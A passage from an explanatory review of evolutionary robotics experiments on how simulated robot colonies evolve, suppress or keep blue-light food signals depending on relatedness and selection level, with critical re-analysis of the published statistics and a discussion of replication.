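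(0.30 / 0.024) / (0.30 / 0.024 + 0.02 / 0.024 + 0.68 / 0.953) = 0.89

Two-thirds of the light comes from the open floor, but it is spread so thinly that the food is by far the brightest place in the arena. If the robots were scattered evenly, each of the three areas would get about 0.33.

In the random-light experiment, light was significantly more concentrated at the food than in the rest of the arena in every generation after the second (p < 0.001). From generation 9 to the end, robots were also significantly attracted to blue light (p < 0.001), with an average response *b* of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team tested this attraction with a sign test, which considers only how many replicates point each way, so p < 0.001 requires at least 18 of the 20 replicates to show attraction in each of those generations.

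These figures strongly support the 2007 random-light result that robots evolve to follow blue light even when no robot can signal. The light in this experiment is only a cue, because selection could not change when it came on.

### The information index

Even when light is concentrated at the food, it may be of little use to a robot across the arena, because that robot's camera also picks up every lit robot in between. Mitri and colleagues therefore devised an index of information, *I*, based on what the robots saw. It draws on entropy, the measure of uncertainty Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, and on earlier analyses of bee dances and fire ants' odour trails.

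At each time step until a robot reached the food, the team ranked the four quadrants of its camera image from the one with the most blue light to the one with the least, and noted the rank of the quadrant that contained the food. Over many steps this gives four proportions, *p*₁ to *p*₄, which add up to 1. The proportion *p*₁, for example, is the share of steps in which the food lay in the brightest quadrant. The entropy is

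*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

It is 0 when the food always lies in the quadrant of the same rank. It reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any of them. The index is the share of this maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

*I* = (1.39 − *H*) / 1.39

Suppose the food lies in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the other three 16% of the time. Then

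*H* = −(0.52 × ln 0.52 + 3 × 0.16 × ln 0.16) = 0.34 + 0.88 = 1.22

*I* = (1.39 − 1.22) / 1.39 = 0.12

A robot that always drove towards the most blue light would then choose the right quadrant about twice as often as one that drove off at random, so an *I* of 0.12 is more useful than its place near the bottom of the scale suggests. Other proportions also give an *I* of about 0.12, for example if the food lies in the four quadrants, from brightest to dimmest, 50%, 23%, 15% and 12% of the time.

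The index *I* measures predictability in any direction, so it would also equal 1 if the food always lay in the dimmest quadrant, and lights that consistently led away from the food would raise it. It also includes steps in which a robot sees no blue light and the four quadrants tie. If ties contribute no pattern, *I* falls as the arena gets darker, even if the remaining lights are in the same places. The reliability index *R*, which the team used in its next study, excludes those steps.

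### When light emission could evolve

In the first three generations of the evolved-light experiment, the robots emitted light about half the time in every part of the arena, because random weights make the light output positive as often as negative.

| Generation | What happened in the evolved-light experiment |
|---|---|
| 16 | Information peaks at *I* = 0.12 |
| 16 to 46 | Information falls steeply |
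| after 22 | Information stays below that in the random-light experiment |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising |
| 36 to 200 | Attraction falls |
| after 52 | Robots light up less at the food than at the poison or elsewhere |
| about 50 to 100 | Information settles at a low level |

For the first 16 generations, light had much the same effect as in the random-light experiment. Once light was attracting competitors to the food, robots that emitted less light near the food were more likely to become parents.

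Attraction to light kept rising for 20 generations after the light's information about the food had begun to fall, because selection favours following the light as long as doing so is useful. At generation 20 or 30 it was still useful, though less than before. A similar delay appears at the start of the random-light experiment, where light was concentrated at the food several generations before robots were reliably drawn to it.

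The timing supports the 2007 explanation. Attraction to light rose first, and the difference in light emission between the food and the rest of the arena became consistent only after generation 52. The two processes overlapped, however, since total emission was already falling while attraction was still rising.

Mitri and colleagues also report that emission fell more near the food than elsewhere, which implies that the open floor became darker too, but less so. This is strong evidence against false signalling, since selection seems to have reduced emission away from the food rather than increased it. The light there was mostly what remained after selection had removed the light at the food. Whether such a strategy still counts as deceptive depends partly on the definition.

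The general dimming may also explain why information fell for more than 30 generations before the robots were consistently darker at the food than elsewhere. When robots emit less light everywhere, *I* falls, both because fewer feeding robots are lit and because other robots more often see no blue light at all. The team does not separate this effect from the effect of a change in where the robots lit up.

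### Why some light remained

Selection did not completely eliminate light emission at the food. *I* settled above zero, and the robots were still attracted to blue light at generation 500. Their average response from generation 36 onwards was 0.06, less than a third of the level in the random-light experiment but significantly above zero throughout.

The team's explanation is a feedback between information, attraction and selection. A feeding robot loses points by lighting up only if its light attracts others, and robots evolve to approach light only if doing so helps them find food. When feeding robots emit less light, light becomes a less reliable guide to food, and attraction to it weakens over the following generations. A robot that still lights up at the food then attracts fewer competitors and loses fewer points, so selection against lighting up weakens.

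Selection against lighting up near food weakens as the other robots respond less to light. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot that lights up whenever it feeds loses 100 points per trial when the others respond to light at a level of 0.2. If the loss is proportional to the response, it falls to 30 points at 0.06. Two robots with equally good genomes can easily differ by more than 30 points because one started closer to the food, so a robot that lights up will often get into the top 200 anyway. Mutation keeps producing such robots, and the population settles where selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them.

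Crowding helps to keep the light informative. In the last ten generations the average robot was lit for 13% of its time at the food. If eight robots are feeding and each is independently lit 13% of the time, at least one is lit about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.87⁸ = 0.67), so the food can remain fairly bright even though most of the robots there are dark. The food would go dark only if almost no robots in the population lit up, and long before that point a robot gains little by switching off its own light while a neighbour's is on.

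Evidence for the feedback comes from how strongly selection acted against light near the food. The team measured this in each generation of each replicate by correlating how often the 1,000 robots lit up at the food with how well they scored. Selection against light was stronger when dark robots had a greater tendency to score better. It tended to be stronger in generations in which robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation predicts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between attraction and selection pressure averaged 0.13, with a standard deviation across replicates of 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 replicates.

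With 500 generations per replicate, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance, so significance in 11 of 20 replicates is modest support. The correlation would also be weak if lighting up always lowered scores only slightly compared with the effects of luck and driving ability, in which case the measure may be too noisy to test the explanation well. The shape of the curves is better evidence, because attraction kept rising when light was random but fell when light could evolve, and selection pressure declined along with attraction after generation 36.

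The final state may not have been a true equilibrium. Floreano and colleagues reported in 2007 that attraction to blue light still fell significantly in the last 200 generations, whereas the 2009 paper places the fall between generations 36 and 200. Suppression might have continued very slowly past generation 500.

Mitri suggests in her thesis that the same feedback may operate in animal societies that police cheats. If policing makes cheating rare, individuals gain little by policing, so policing weakens and some cheating persists. In an interview for the science news article *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (Zyga, 2009), she said some light remained because evolutionary processes "do not necessarily lead to 'optimal' solutions". A mathematical model that calculated the best strategy for a sender would have predicted complete darkness at the food.

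### A run with fewer mutations

If mutation keeps replacing the lit robots that selection removes, fewer mutations should mean less light. Mitri and colleagues tested this by cutting mutation and crossover to a hundredth of their usual rates from generation 250 onwards. They could not do so from the start, because populations with so few mutations lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging.

The journal article and the thesis give different mutation rates for this experiment. The article's main text says the rate was cut from 0.1 to 0.001 "per locus", while the thesis says it was cut from 0.01 to 0.0001. The article's methods section gives the ordinary rate as 0.01 for each of the genome's 264 bits, which agrees with the thesis. The two versions may describe the same runs. If "locus" in the article means a whole gene of eight bits, a rate of 0.01 per bit changes a gene with a probability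 of 0.077, and a rate of 0.0001 changes it with a probability of 0.0008. To the nearest power of ten, those are 0.1 and 0.001. A rate of 0.1 per bit would have flipped an average of about 26 bits in each offspring.

Based on the thesis's figures, 97% of offspring had no flipped bits at the reduced mutation rate, compared with 7% at the ordinary rate. But the frequency with which robots emitted light near the food fell by only a third, from 0.12 to 0.08 (p < 0.001). Neither information (p = 0.48) nor attraction (p = 0.36) changed significantly.

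The team proposes that light near the food didn't change because robots with fewer harmful mutations forage better, so more of them gather there and make up for the light that each no longer emits. They report a concentration of 0.91 for robots near the food, compared with 0.83 at the ordinary rates. They don't define this figure, but it can't be the share of a colony that is feeding, because only eight robots in ten can feed at once. If it is at least proportional to the number of robots at the food, the extra robots don't fully make up for the lost light. The product of concentration and light per robot falls from about 0.10 (0.83 × 0.12) to about 0.07 (0.91 × 0.08), which would mean about a quarter less light. The extra robots might make up the whole difference if the figure is on some other scale, but it is also possible that information fell somewhat and 20 replicates were too few to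 detect it.

The spread of the results is also odd. The article reports the reduced frequency as 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and its methods section states that such figures describe the 20 replicates. For a quantity between 0 and 1 that averages 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.24 is close to the maximum possible, and would mean that most replicates went almost completely dark while one or two stayed very bright. In most populations, mutation would then have been the main source of the remaining light at the food, which is a stronger result than a drop of one-third. But the standard deviation might instead describe individual robots, or be a misprint, so the published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the remaining light depends on mutation.

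### How much the robots differed

The average frequency of 13% came from a minority of robots, some of which lit up near the food most of the time. Mitri and colleagues looked at all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 replicates and found that 61.5% never emitted light near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. That 11.2% accounts for at least two-fifths of the average, since 0.112 × 0.5 gives 0.056 of the 0.13.

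The response to light also varied. The average was 0.05, but 32.6% of the robots were repelled by blue light and 36.1% had an attraction more than twice the average. The attraction in this last group was strong only relative to the average, since a robot that approached the light in 40 of 100 tests and retreated in 29 would exceed the threshold of 0.1. Chance probably accounts for part of the spread, because a robot that is indifferent to light will seldom approach and retreat equally often in 100 short tests.

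Robots competing within the same population varied in their response to light almost as much as robots across all 20 replicates. The standard deviation averaged 0.15 within a population and was 0.16 across all 200,000 robots. A typical colony contained both robots that followed light and robots that avoided it.

In theory, a trait varies more when selection on it is weaker, because fewer of the unusual individuals fail to reproduce. The robots' responses fit this prediction, varying more when light emission could evolve, and following light mattered little, than when emission was random (0.15 against 0.13, p < 0.01). The difference is small, but the experimenters knew which condition had the weaker selection. In 1992, Houle had compared traits in real organisms and not found the predicted pattern. Mitri and colleagues object that researchers making such comparisons have to guess how strong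 selection is, for example by assuming that it acts more strongly on life-history traits than on the form of the body.

They propose that the same process could explain why communication varies so much in many species whose members have conflicting interests. Their example is moths, whose many camouflage colour patterns within one species have long puzzled naturalists. Mitri told Zyga, "We do not claim that our robots are the same as any animals," and described the results as suggestions for what biologists might test next.

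### What the lights cost the colony

The robots lit up away from the food because light near it was suppressed, and they were still attracted to light because it carried some remaining information. Neither fact explains why colonies with working lights scored 4.7% lower than their controls.

Mitri examined this in her thesis by grouping the robots of the last ten generations by their response to blue light and comparing the groups' average scores. Robots with a response of 0.09, a slight attraction, had the highest average, 0.29. The groups with responses from −0.29 to 0.37, which included 97.7% of the robots, did not score significantly lower than the best group. The remaining 2.3%, the most strongly attracted and the most strongly repelled, averaged 0.01. Mitri concludes that these robots account for the lower overall performance.

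The flat curve is good evidence for the feedback. If a robot can be moderately attracted or repelled without any clear effect on its score, selection on its response is weak, and the variety of responses is expected.

The claim about the 2.3% explains less than it appears to. Suppose all the other robots scored 0.29, which is generous, since that is the score of the best group. The average over the whole population would be

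0.977 × 0.29 + 0.023 × 0.01 = 0.284

This is 2.2% below 0.29. Even if the control colonies had no such failures, the extreme robots would account for less than half of a 4.7% loss.

It also isn't certain that these robots' response to light caused their low scores. It could have, because the weights on a robot's blue inputs have no effect in an arena without blue light. A mutation that makes a robot rush towards blue light or flee from it is therefore harmless in a control colony but could be disastrous in a colony with working lights. Robots that score near zero hardly ever become parents, so most of the 2.3% must be new mutants, and working lights would add one more way for a mutation to ruin a robot's foraging. But a change in the weights that wrecks a robot's driving in general could also produce an extreme result in a half-second test of its response to light, and that robot would do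 badly in a control colony too. Mitri does not report how many control robots scored near zero, which would help to separate the two possibilities.

The rest of the loss must come from the ordinary robots. A shortfall of 2% or 3% spread over 97.7% of the population could easily go undetected when scores within a single group had a standard deviation of 0.16. Part of it may come from robots that followed lights on the open floor and reached the food late, which was the explanation given in 2007. Another part may come from selection, which is a little less efficient at picking good foragers when the top 200 robots owe their places partly to being dark at the food. Measuring how much feeding time robots lost by following lights would test the first possibility, but the thesis gives no such figure.

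## The 2011 experiments: signal reliability at five levels of relatedness

The 2007 and 2009 experiments used colonies of clones and colonies of unrelated robots. Most social animals live in groups between those extremes. Mitri and colleagues tested intermediate levels of relatedness in a study published online in 2010 and in print in 2011. They bred colonies at five levels of relatedness and measured at each level how well the blue light indicated the location of the food.

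All five treatments used individual-level selection. In the 2007 experiments, even unrelated robots had evolved useful signals under colony-level selection, so it would have been a weaker test of kinship. Each colony had eight robots instead of ten, and the food source was smaller, with a radius of 8 cm, so only six robots could feed at once. In each generation the best 160 of the 800 robots became parents. The team ran 30 replicates of 500 generations at each level of relatedness, for 150 populations, and averaged the results over the last 20 generations.

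### Setting relatedness by mixing clones

Relatedness here is the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the robot sending it. Each of the eight robots can signal to the other seven, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of sender and receiver. To find *r*, one counts the pairs in which both robots have the same genome. In a 3:3:2 colony, three robots carry one genome, three carry another and two carry a third, so the number of such pairs is

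3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14

and *r* = 14/56 = 0.25. The same count gives the other levels:

| Copies of each genome in a colony | Pairs of clones | *r* | Genomes per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight different genomes | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 3:3:2 | 14 | 0.25 | 300 |
| 1:1:6 | 30 | 0.54 | 300 |
| 1:7 | 42 | 0.75 | 200 |
| eight copies of one genome | 56 | 1 | 100 |

Mitri explains in her thesis that she chose colonies of eight because they allow evenly spaced levels of relatedness (*r*). A colony of ten split 1:9 has an *r* of 0.80 and one split 2:8 has 0.64, so no mixture of ten comes close to 0.75. With eight robots, she used 0.54 as the nearest available value to 0.5, although a 3:5 colony is just as near at 0.46.

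### The reliability index

The team calculated the new index, *R*, in the same way as the information index *I* from the 2009 study, but counted only the steps at which a robot saw some blue light. Unlike *I*, *R* does not fall merely because the arena gets darker.

*R* and *I* can differ widely. Suppose a robot sees no blue light 40% of the time. When it does see blue light, the food lies in the brightest quadrant of its camera image 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. Those proportions give *R* = 0.32. If the steps without blue light are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the overall proportions become 52%, 16%, 16% and 16%, and *I* is 0.12. In Mitri's colonies of clones, *I* averaged 0.16 and *R* averaged 0.36 over the last ten generations.

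Like *I*, *R* would be high even if the light consistently led away from the food, which is not quite what reliability ordinarily means. Mitri's glossary defines reliability by the benefit to the receiver, and *R* matches that definition only if the receivers respond appropriately to the signal.

### Performance and reliability rise with relatedness

Across the 150 populations, relatedness correlated with both performance (0.64) and reliability (0.58), and reliability correlated with performance (0.84; p < 0.001 for all three). Populations at the same level of relatedness still differed a good deal. The correlation of 0.58 means that relatedness accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability.

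Performance increased significantly between *r* = 0 and *r* = 0.75, then levelled off. Colonies of seven clones and one unrelated robot did as well as colonies of eight clones (p = 0.89).

Mitri and colleagues attribute the trend to kin selection. A robot that attracts others to the food may lose its place, but the success of any clones among them makes up for some of the loss, and the average gain is proportional to *r*.

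Taken literally, Hamilton's rule favours signalling wherever *r* exceeds *c*/*b*, which predicts a threshold instead of a steady rise. But *c*/*b* rises during a trial as the places at the food fill up. While there is still room, a low *r* is enough to favour signalling. Once six robots are feeding, a newcomer that pushes the signaller aside gains about as much as the signaller loses, so the genome gains nothing even if the two are clones. Averaged over a trial, the threshold should lie below 1, and extra relatedness above it should make little difference. That would fit the flat stretch between 0.75 and 1, but the team did not measure *b* or *c*, so this account is untested.

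### Robots that could not see blue light

Relatedness might also affect performance independently of light. For example, populations of unrelated robots contain eight times as many genomes as populations of clones. To check for such effects, the team repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light. These robots could still emit it, and their emission patterns could change over the generations, but the light no longer affected any robot's score.

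Among the blind robots, the correlation between relatedness and performance was 0.12 (p = 0.15). With 150 populations in each experiment, the difference between 0.64 and 0.12 is more than five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that relatedness improved performance mainly through the lights. A small effect by another route remains possible, since an earlier version of the experiment in Mitri's thesis, with 20 replicates at each level, showed a slightly stronger trend among blind robots (rank correlation 0.17, p = 0.07).

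At *r* = 0, sighted robots signalled less reliably and scored lower than blind ones (both p < 0.001). The lower reliability agrees with the 2009 findings, since selection suppresses light near the food only when other robots can see it. The low *R* is also evidence against consistent false signalling, which would have made the food's direction more predictable.

Mitri and colleagues also attribute the lower scores to the loss of information about the food. That can't be the whole explanation, because the blind robots could not use the information either. Seeing the light must do some harm, perhaps because robots follow lights on the open floor. The 2007 team had found the same kind of drop in scores relative to colonies whose lights did not work. The 2011 experiments repeated that result with a different control and colony size, but did not establish the cause.

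### Where the robots lit up

As relatedness rose, robots lit up more often near the food (a correlation of 0.46) and less often near the poison (−0.49) and on the open floor (−0.36). All three changes made the food stand out more.

As relatedness rose, the robots emitted light more often at the food and less often elsewhere, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The total frequency of light emission did not correlate significantly with relatedness (0.1, p = 0.24), so an observer who only counted flashes would have missed the effect of kinship.

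Unrelated robots lit up on the open floor more often than clones did, but this does not show that they evolved to mislead. Selection favors clones that turn off lights that would confuse their copies, and unrelated robots face no such pressure. The difference could therefore come entirely from selection reducing the clones' signaling there.

### Why counting signals is misleading

Biologists seldom know what an animal perceives, so they often use the frequency of signalling to estimate how reliable the signals are. Mitri and colleagues tested this method by comparing the 30 replicates at each level of relatedness. A good measure of reliability should be higher in populations that perform better.

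Signaling frequency was not consistently correlated with performance. Populations that emitted more light scored lower at *r* = 0 (a correlation of −0.49) and much higher at *r* = 1 (0.88), with no significant relationship at the three levels in between. Signal reliability had a correlation of more than 0.6 with performance at every level of relatedness above 0. At *r* = 0, where light was unreliable in every replicate, the correlation was −0.2 and not significant.

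One likely cause of the reversal, which the team does not discuss, is that the total frequency depends on where robots spend their time. Suppose that clones have their lights on for 90% of their time at the food and 30% elsewhere. If they spend half the trial at the food, their lights are on 60% of the time. If they forage better and spend 70% of the trial there, the figure rises to 72%. Suppose also that unrelated robots have their lights on for 10% of their time at the food and 40% elsewhere. The same improvement in foraging lowers their total from 25% to 19%. Better foraging would then increase light emission among clones and reduce it among unrelated robots, even if no robot changed its signalling strategy.

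Another possible contributor at *r* = 1 is whether the robots marked the food or the poison. In 2007, the clones that lit up at the food outscored those that lit up at the poison, and they could keep their lights on for as long as they fed. If both systems evolved again, a high signaling frequency would partly reflect which system a population had.

*R* has a weaker form of the same problem. When robots find the food quickly, more of the lit robots are gathered there, so good foraging can make light more reliable, just as reliable light can improve foraging. The correlation of 0.84 therefore does not measure how much reliable signals helped. The comparison with blind robots is better evidence that they did.

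*R* had a significantly higher correlation with performance than frequency did at only two levels of relatedness, *r* = 0.54 and 0.75. At *r* = 1, where robots light up mainly to inform clones, frequency predicted performance very well.

Signal frequency is an ambiguous measure of reliability in animals too. Mitri and colleagues point out that barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, whereas ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Biologists take both as evidence of reliable signalling among kin. A begging chick gets food at its nest-mates' expense, while an alarm call mostly helps others, so biologists have to know who benefits from a signal to predict whether kin will use it more or less. The team suggests measuring what receivers perceive instead, which is easy with a robot's camera and may become possible in animals as neuroscience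 and genetics advance.

### Charging robots for light

Signalling without a penalty may be unusual, so the team repeated the experiment, deducting 0.04 points for every step a robot had its light on. A robot that feeds for 800 steps with its light on would lose 32 points, or 4% of what it earns. The team added the deducted points back afterwards to compare foraging ability.

Relatedness, reliability and performance were associated in much the same way as before. The frequency of light emission changed more. It now rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.48), probably because the charge gave robots a reason to turn off lights that brought them nothing. Frequency also became a better predictor of performance at the higher levels of relatedness:

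| *r* | Frequency and performance, free light | Reliability and performance, free light | Frequency and performance, charged light | Reliability and performance, charged light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | −0.2 (not significant) | −0.37 | above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | not significant | above 0.6 | −0.45 | −0.35 (p = 0.053) |
| 0.54 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
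| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |

Mitri and colleagues conclude that more reliable signalling goes with better performance whether or not there is a penalty for producing light. This holds in eight of the ten cases. At *r* = 0.25 with the penalty, more reliable populations tended to do worse, though the result narrowly missed significance. With the penalty, reliability predicted performance significantly better than signalling frequency did only at *r* = 0. The evidence for using *R* instead of signalling frequency is therefore strongest when there is no penalty and relatedness is intermediate.

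The charge does not test Zahavi's handicap principle, because every robot paid the same amount per step.

### Is kinship the cause?

The number of genomes could confound the result for signalling, even though it made little difference to foraging. Selection tends to be more efficient in populations with more genetic variety, because chance plays a smaller part. If selection opposed lighting up at the food at every level of relatedness, it might have reduced this behaviour more among the unrelated robots, which had 800 genomes, than among the clones, which had 100.

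Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, studied the same problem in living bacteria. Cells of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release signal molecules that prompt their neighbours to secrete enzymes, which in this experiment digested protein the cells needed to grow. The team started each culture from one, two or ten clones, so relatedness was high, intermediate or low. After 20 rounds of growth and mixing (about 120 generations), cells from the low-relatedness treatment produced less signal and responded to it less.

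Popat and colleagues compared the evolved bacteria with their ancestor. The signalling gene had become less active than in the ancestor at low relatedness and more active at high relatedness. Selection against signalling in every treatment could not have caused the increase, so differences in the speed of selection do not explain the result.

The evidence from the robots supports the same conclusion, though less directly. First-generation robots emitted light about equally often everywhere, and closely related robots evolved to emit it more often at the food than elsewhere. In the 2007 experiments, individually selected clones also outscored their controls. Neither result would be expected if selection had acted against light at the food.

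Mixtures of clones represent natural families imperfectly. Full siblings share about half their genes by descent, while two robots in a mixed colony share either their whole genome or no more than any two robots in the population. In a 1:7 colony, the seven clones have an average relatedness of 0.86 to their colony-mates and the eighth robot has 0, so no robot has the colony's average of 0.75. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) discuss this difference in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, which used the same mixtures in a different foraging task.

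Waibel and colleagues argue that average relatedness is what matters as long as individuals cannot favour their kin. Their robots could not do so because they looked alike, started from random positions and could not remember past encounters. The argument also applies to the 2011 light experiments, where kin and strangers alike could see a robot's light, but not to animals that recognise relatives or stay close to them. In nature, competition between neighbouring relatives can cancel the benefits of kinship. The light experiments avoided this competition, except around the food, because the experimenters scattered each generation's offspring across all the colonies.

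Clones also inherit the weights for emitting light together with those for responding to it. Among siblings, reproduction can separate the two, so one sibling may send a signal that another has not inherited the right response to. Matching signals and responses may therefore evolve more easily in colonies of clones than in families with the same average relatedness.

Average relatedness may also be a poorer guide to the evolution of light signals than it was in Waibel and colleagues' task. They fixed the value of each shared food item, so sharing one was worth the same whatever the other robots did. The value of a light depends on whether other robots approach it, how many lights are already on and whether there is room at the food. When payoffs interact like this, two colonies with the same average relatedness could favour different behaviour. The 2011 experiments could have tested this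 with colonies of eight, since a 4:2:1:1 mixture has 12 + 2 = 14 pairs of clones and the same *r* of 0.25 as the 3:3:2 mixture. Neither study compared different mixtures with the same *r*.

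## Later experiments and the question of replication

One laboratory has found in three studies that unrelated robots under individual-level selection mark the food poorly. The studies used different controls, and the last also changed the sizes of the colony and the food source.

| Study | Robots per colony | Places at the food | Replicates | Control | Result for unrelated robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
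| 2007 | 10 | 8 | 20 | lights that did not work | light mainly away from the food, scores 4.7% lower |
| 2009 | 10 | 8 | 20 | lights that came on at random | less light at the food than elsewhere after generation 52 |
| 2011 | 8 | 6 | 30 | robots that could not see blue light | less reliable light, lower scores |

Each study had 20 or 30 replicates, so the result is very unlikely to depend on a lucky set of starting genomes. But the replicates all run on the same program, so an error in it would affect every one.

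The three studies share most of their authors and very probably their software. Waibel and colleagues ran their 2009 token experiments in Enki, an open-source robot simulator. Its lead programmer, Stéphane Magnenat, wrote it partly while working in Floreano's laboratory. He also co-authored the 2007 paper, and Mitri credits him with setting up the light experiments. If the simulator models the way robots push each other around the food incorrectly, all three studies probably contain the same error. This matters because crowding makes it a disadvantage for robots to light up near the food.

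The book chapter *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) should not count as a fourth study, because it has the same title as the thesis chapter on the 2007 experiments and probably describes the same work. Mitri's online summary of the project, *The evolution of communication in robots*, lists only the three papers in the table as experimental work.

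It is uncertain whether any other group has rerun the light experiments. The closest independent studies used different agents and tasks, so for now the finding rests on one laboratory's work.

### What a good replication would need

A replication could start with a rerun in Enki, which would take little computing time. According to its documentation, Enki simulates groups of robots a hundred times faster than real time on a desktop computer. One population needs 347 days of arena time, which would take about three and a half days to simulate at that speed. Thirty replicates with working lights and 30 without would take one processor 208 days, or 50 processors about four days.

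That would test the original code and analysis, but not the physics. To test the physics, a team would need an independently written simulator and some measurements from real robots. It could place eight or nine s-bots around a food source, light one of them, and measure how much feeding time the lit robot loses, since the whole argument depends on that number. Two hundred one-minute trials would take little more than three hours of running time.

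The 4.7% loss is small enough for a replication to miss. With 20 replicates per condition, a difference of that size reaches p < 0.01 only if the standard deviation between replicates is at most about 5.5% of the mean. At that standard deviation, 30 replicates per condition would detect the loss about nine times in ten. A cautious team would run more, because first published estimates of small effects tend to be too high.

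A replication should also record the light robots emitted on the open floor in every generation, the feeding time they lost to misleading lights, and scores near zero in the control colonies, all of which the original papers left out.

### Helping without lights

The Lausanne group tested the reasoning behind the light experiments on other kinds of behaviour. In the 2009 token study, robots that could not signal evolved under the same four ways of breeding. In the simplest of its three tasks, each robot pushed small tokens alone, and the results helped explain the ranking of the control colonies in 2007. The other two tasks required robots to work together.

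In one of them, the arena held only four large tokens. Each token took two robots to push and gave one point to each of the ten team members. After 300 generations, the best teams of clones scored up to 70% more than the best teams of unrelated robots. The level of selection made no significant difference, since every member of a team received the same points.

Waibel and colleagues suspected that the scoring had handicapped the unrelated robots because it did not distinguish the robots that had done the work from the rest. They therefore gave five points to each of the two pushers and nothing to the others, and equalized the number of genomes. A robot now lost nothing by cooperating, yet unrelated robots under individual-level selection still scored below both groups of clones (p < 0.002). Waibel and colleagues suggest that the clones did better because a clone has to coordinate with only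 one type of partner, while an unrelated robot has to coordinate with nine, which change every generation.

The same handicap may have affected the light experiments, where a signal is useful only if other robots respond to it correctly. Some of the clones' advantage in 2007 could then have come from easier matching between signals and responses, rather than from conflicts of interest among the unrelated robots. Easier matching can't explain the whole advantage, since unrelated robots under colony-level selection faced the same difficulty and still gained from their lights.

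The last task, which mixed small and large tokens, was closest to the problem of marking food. Each large token again gave one point to every member of the team, so a robot could outscore its team-mates by keeping to small ones. Unrelated robots under individual-level selection collected a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones (p < 0.001). Robots in the other three treatments collected a larger share of the large tokens.

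Robots stopped helping under the same treatment in which robots had earlier stopped marking the food. Waibel and colleagues cite the 2007 result as converging evidence from robots with different bodies and sensors. The agreement makes it more likely that the dimming near the food reflects a general effect rather than a peculiarity of cameras and blue lights, though agreement between two laboratories would have been stronger evidence.

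### A test of Hamilton's rule

In the light experiments, the researchers could set relatedness but not *b* and *c*, the benefit and the loss in Hamilton's rule, because these depended on how crowded the food was. Waibel and colleagues set both values in a 2011 study. Eight small robots pushed eight food items to a white wall, and an extra output of each robot's controller determined whether the robot kept a reward of *c* points or gave *b* points to the other seven to divide equally.

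The team combined five values of *c*/*b* with five levels of relatedness (*r*) and ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for each of the 25 combinations, 500 populations in all. Robots shared about half the items in the first generation. After 500 generations, they shared most items wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and few wherever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near one half, but the populations diverged. The standardized variance between them was 0.204, compared with 0.018 where *r* was greater and 0.015 where it was smaller.

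The unrelated robots are the most relevant to the light experiments. They evolved to share almost nothing even when *c* was only a hundredth of *b*, so selection acted against helping unrelated robots even when the sacrifice was very small. A robot that lights up at a nearly empty food source in the light arena also gives up very little.

Sharing never disappeared completely because mutation kept reintroducing it, which was also the 2009 light study's explanation for the light that remained at the food. The 2009 study provided only weak evidence that stronger selection against a behaviour leaves less of it, but the sharing robots provide better evidence. Among the combinations in which the rule favoured keeping, sharing came closer to zero the further *r* fell below *c*/*b* (a correlation of 0.64, p < 0.001).

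The parallel is limited. The value of a shared item is fixed, so selection against sharing stays constant as sharing becomes rare, whereas selection against light weakens as robots lose interest in it. Light at the food would therefore probably persist more than sharing among strangers, but the two quantities measure different things and nobody has compared them.

### The same arena, two signalling systems

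In the 2007 experiments, some colonies of clones marked the food and others the poison, and most kept whichever system they had evolved first. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, studied how such differences arise. They used only clones, so no robot had a genetic interest in hiding food from its group.

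Each group consisted of 20 round robots, 7.2 cm across, in an arena 3 m on a side. The arena had no poison and no red light. Its single food patch, 32 cm wide, was in a random place, and a robot could detect it only when standing on it, so the others' lights were its only guide from a distance. The robots could emit blue or green light. The team evolved 20 populations of 100 groups for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by the share of its 1,200 time steps spent on the food.

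In all 20 populations, the robots ended up using one of the two colours at the food, where they showed it 86% of the time on average. Wischmann and colleagues call this the primary colour. In 11 populations the robots hardly used the other colour, and in the remaining nine they often emitted it on the open floor, as a signal that there was no food there.

Populations with the simpler one-signal system scored higher on average (0.196) than those with two signals (0.168, p < 0.001). The article gives the difference as 15.3%, which is roughly the difference divided by the midpoint of the two scores. Relative to the two-signal score, it is about 17%. Both scores are far below the maximum, which is 0.7 because only 14 of the 20 robots fit on the food.

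To find out when the systems diverged, Wischmann and colleagues went back to every generation of every population and blocked one kind of light at a time. In the nine two-signal populations, blocking the second colour on the open floor lowered performance in every generation after the first, so these robots relied on it almost from the start. In the one-signal populations, blocking it there never had a significant effect, and the robots had almost stopped using that colour on the open floor by generation 50.

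The team attributes the split to the chance order in which mutations and recombinations arose and spread. The early divergence supports a role for chance, but not necessarily for order, because each population started from its own 100 random genomes and a difference visible in the second generation could have been present in the first. Restarting one population many times from the same genomes would distinguish the two explanations. If some restarts evolved one signal and others two, later events would matter. If they all ended alike, the starting genomes would have decided the outcome.

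The team then set the populations against each other. It put ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena, and ran 760,000 pairings of groups. One-signal populations lost 43.6% of their performance and two-signal populations only 16.1%, which reversed their order:

| | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| One-signal populations | 0.196 | 0.111 |
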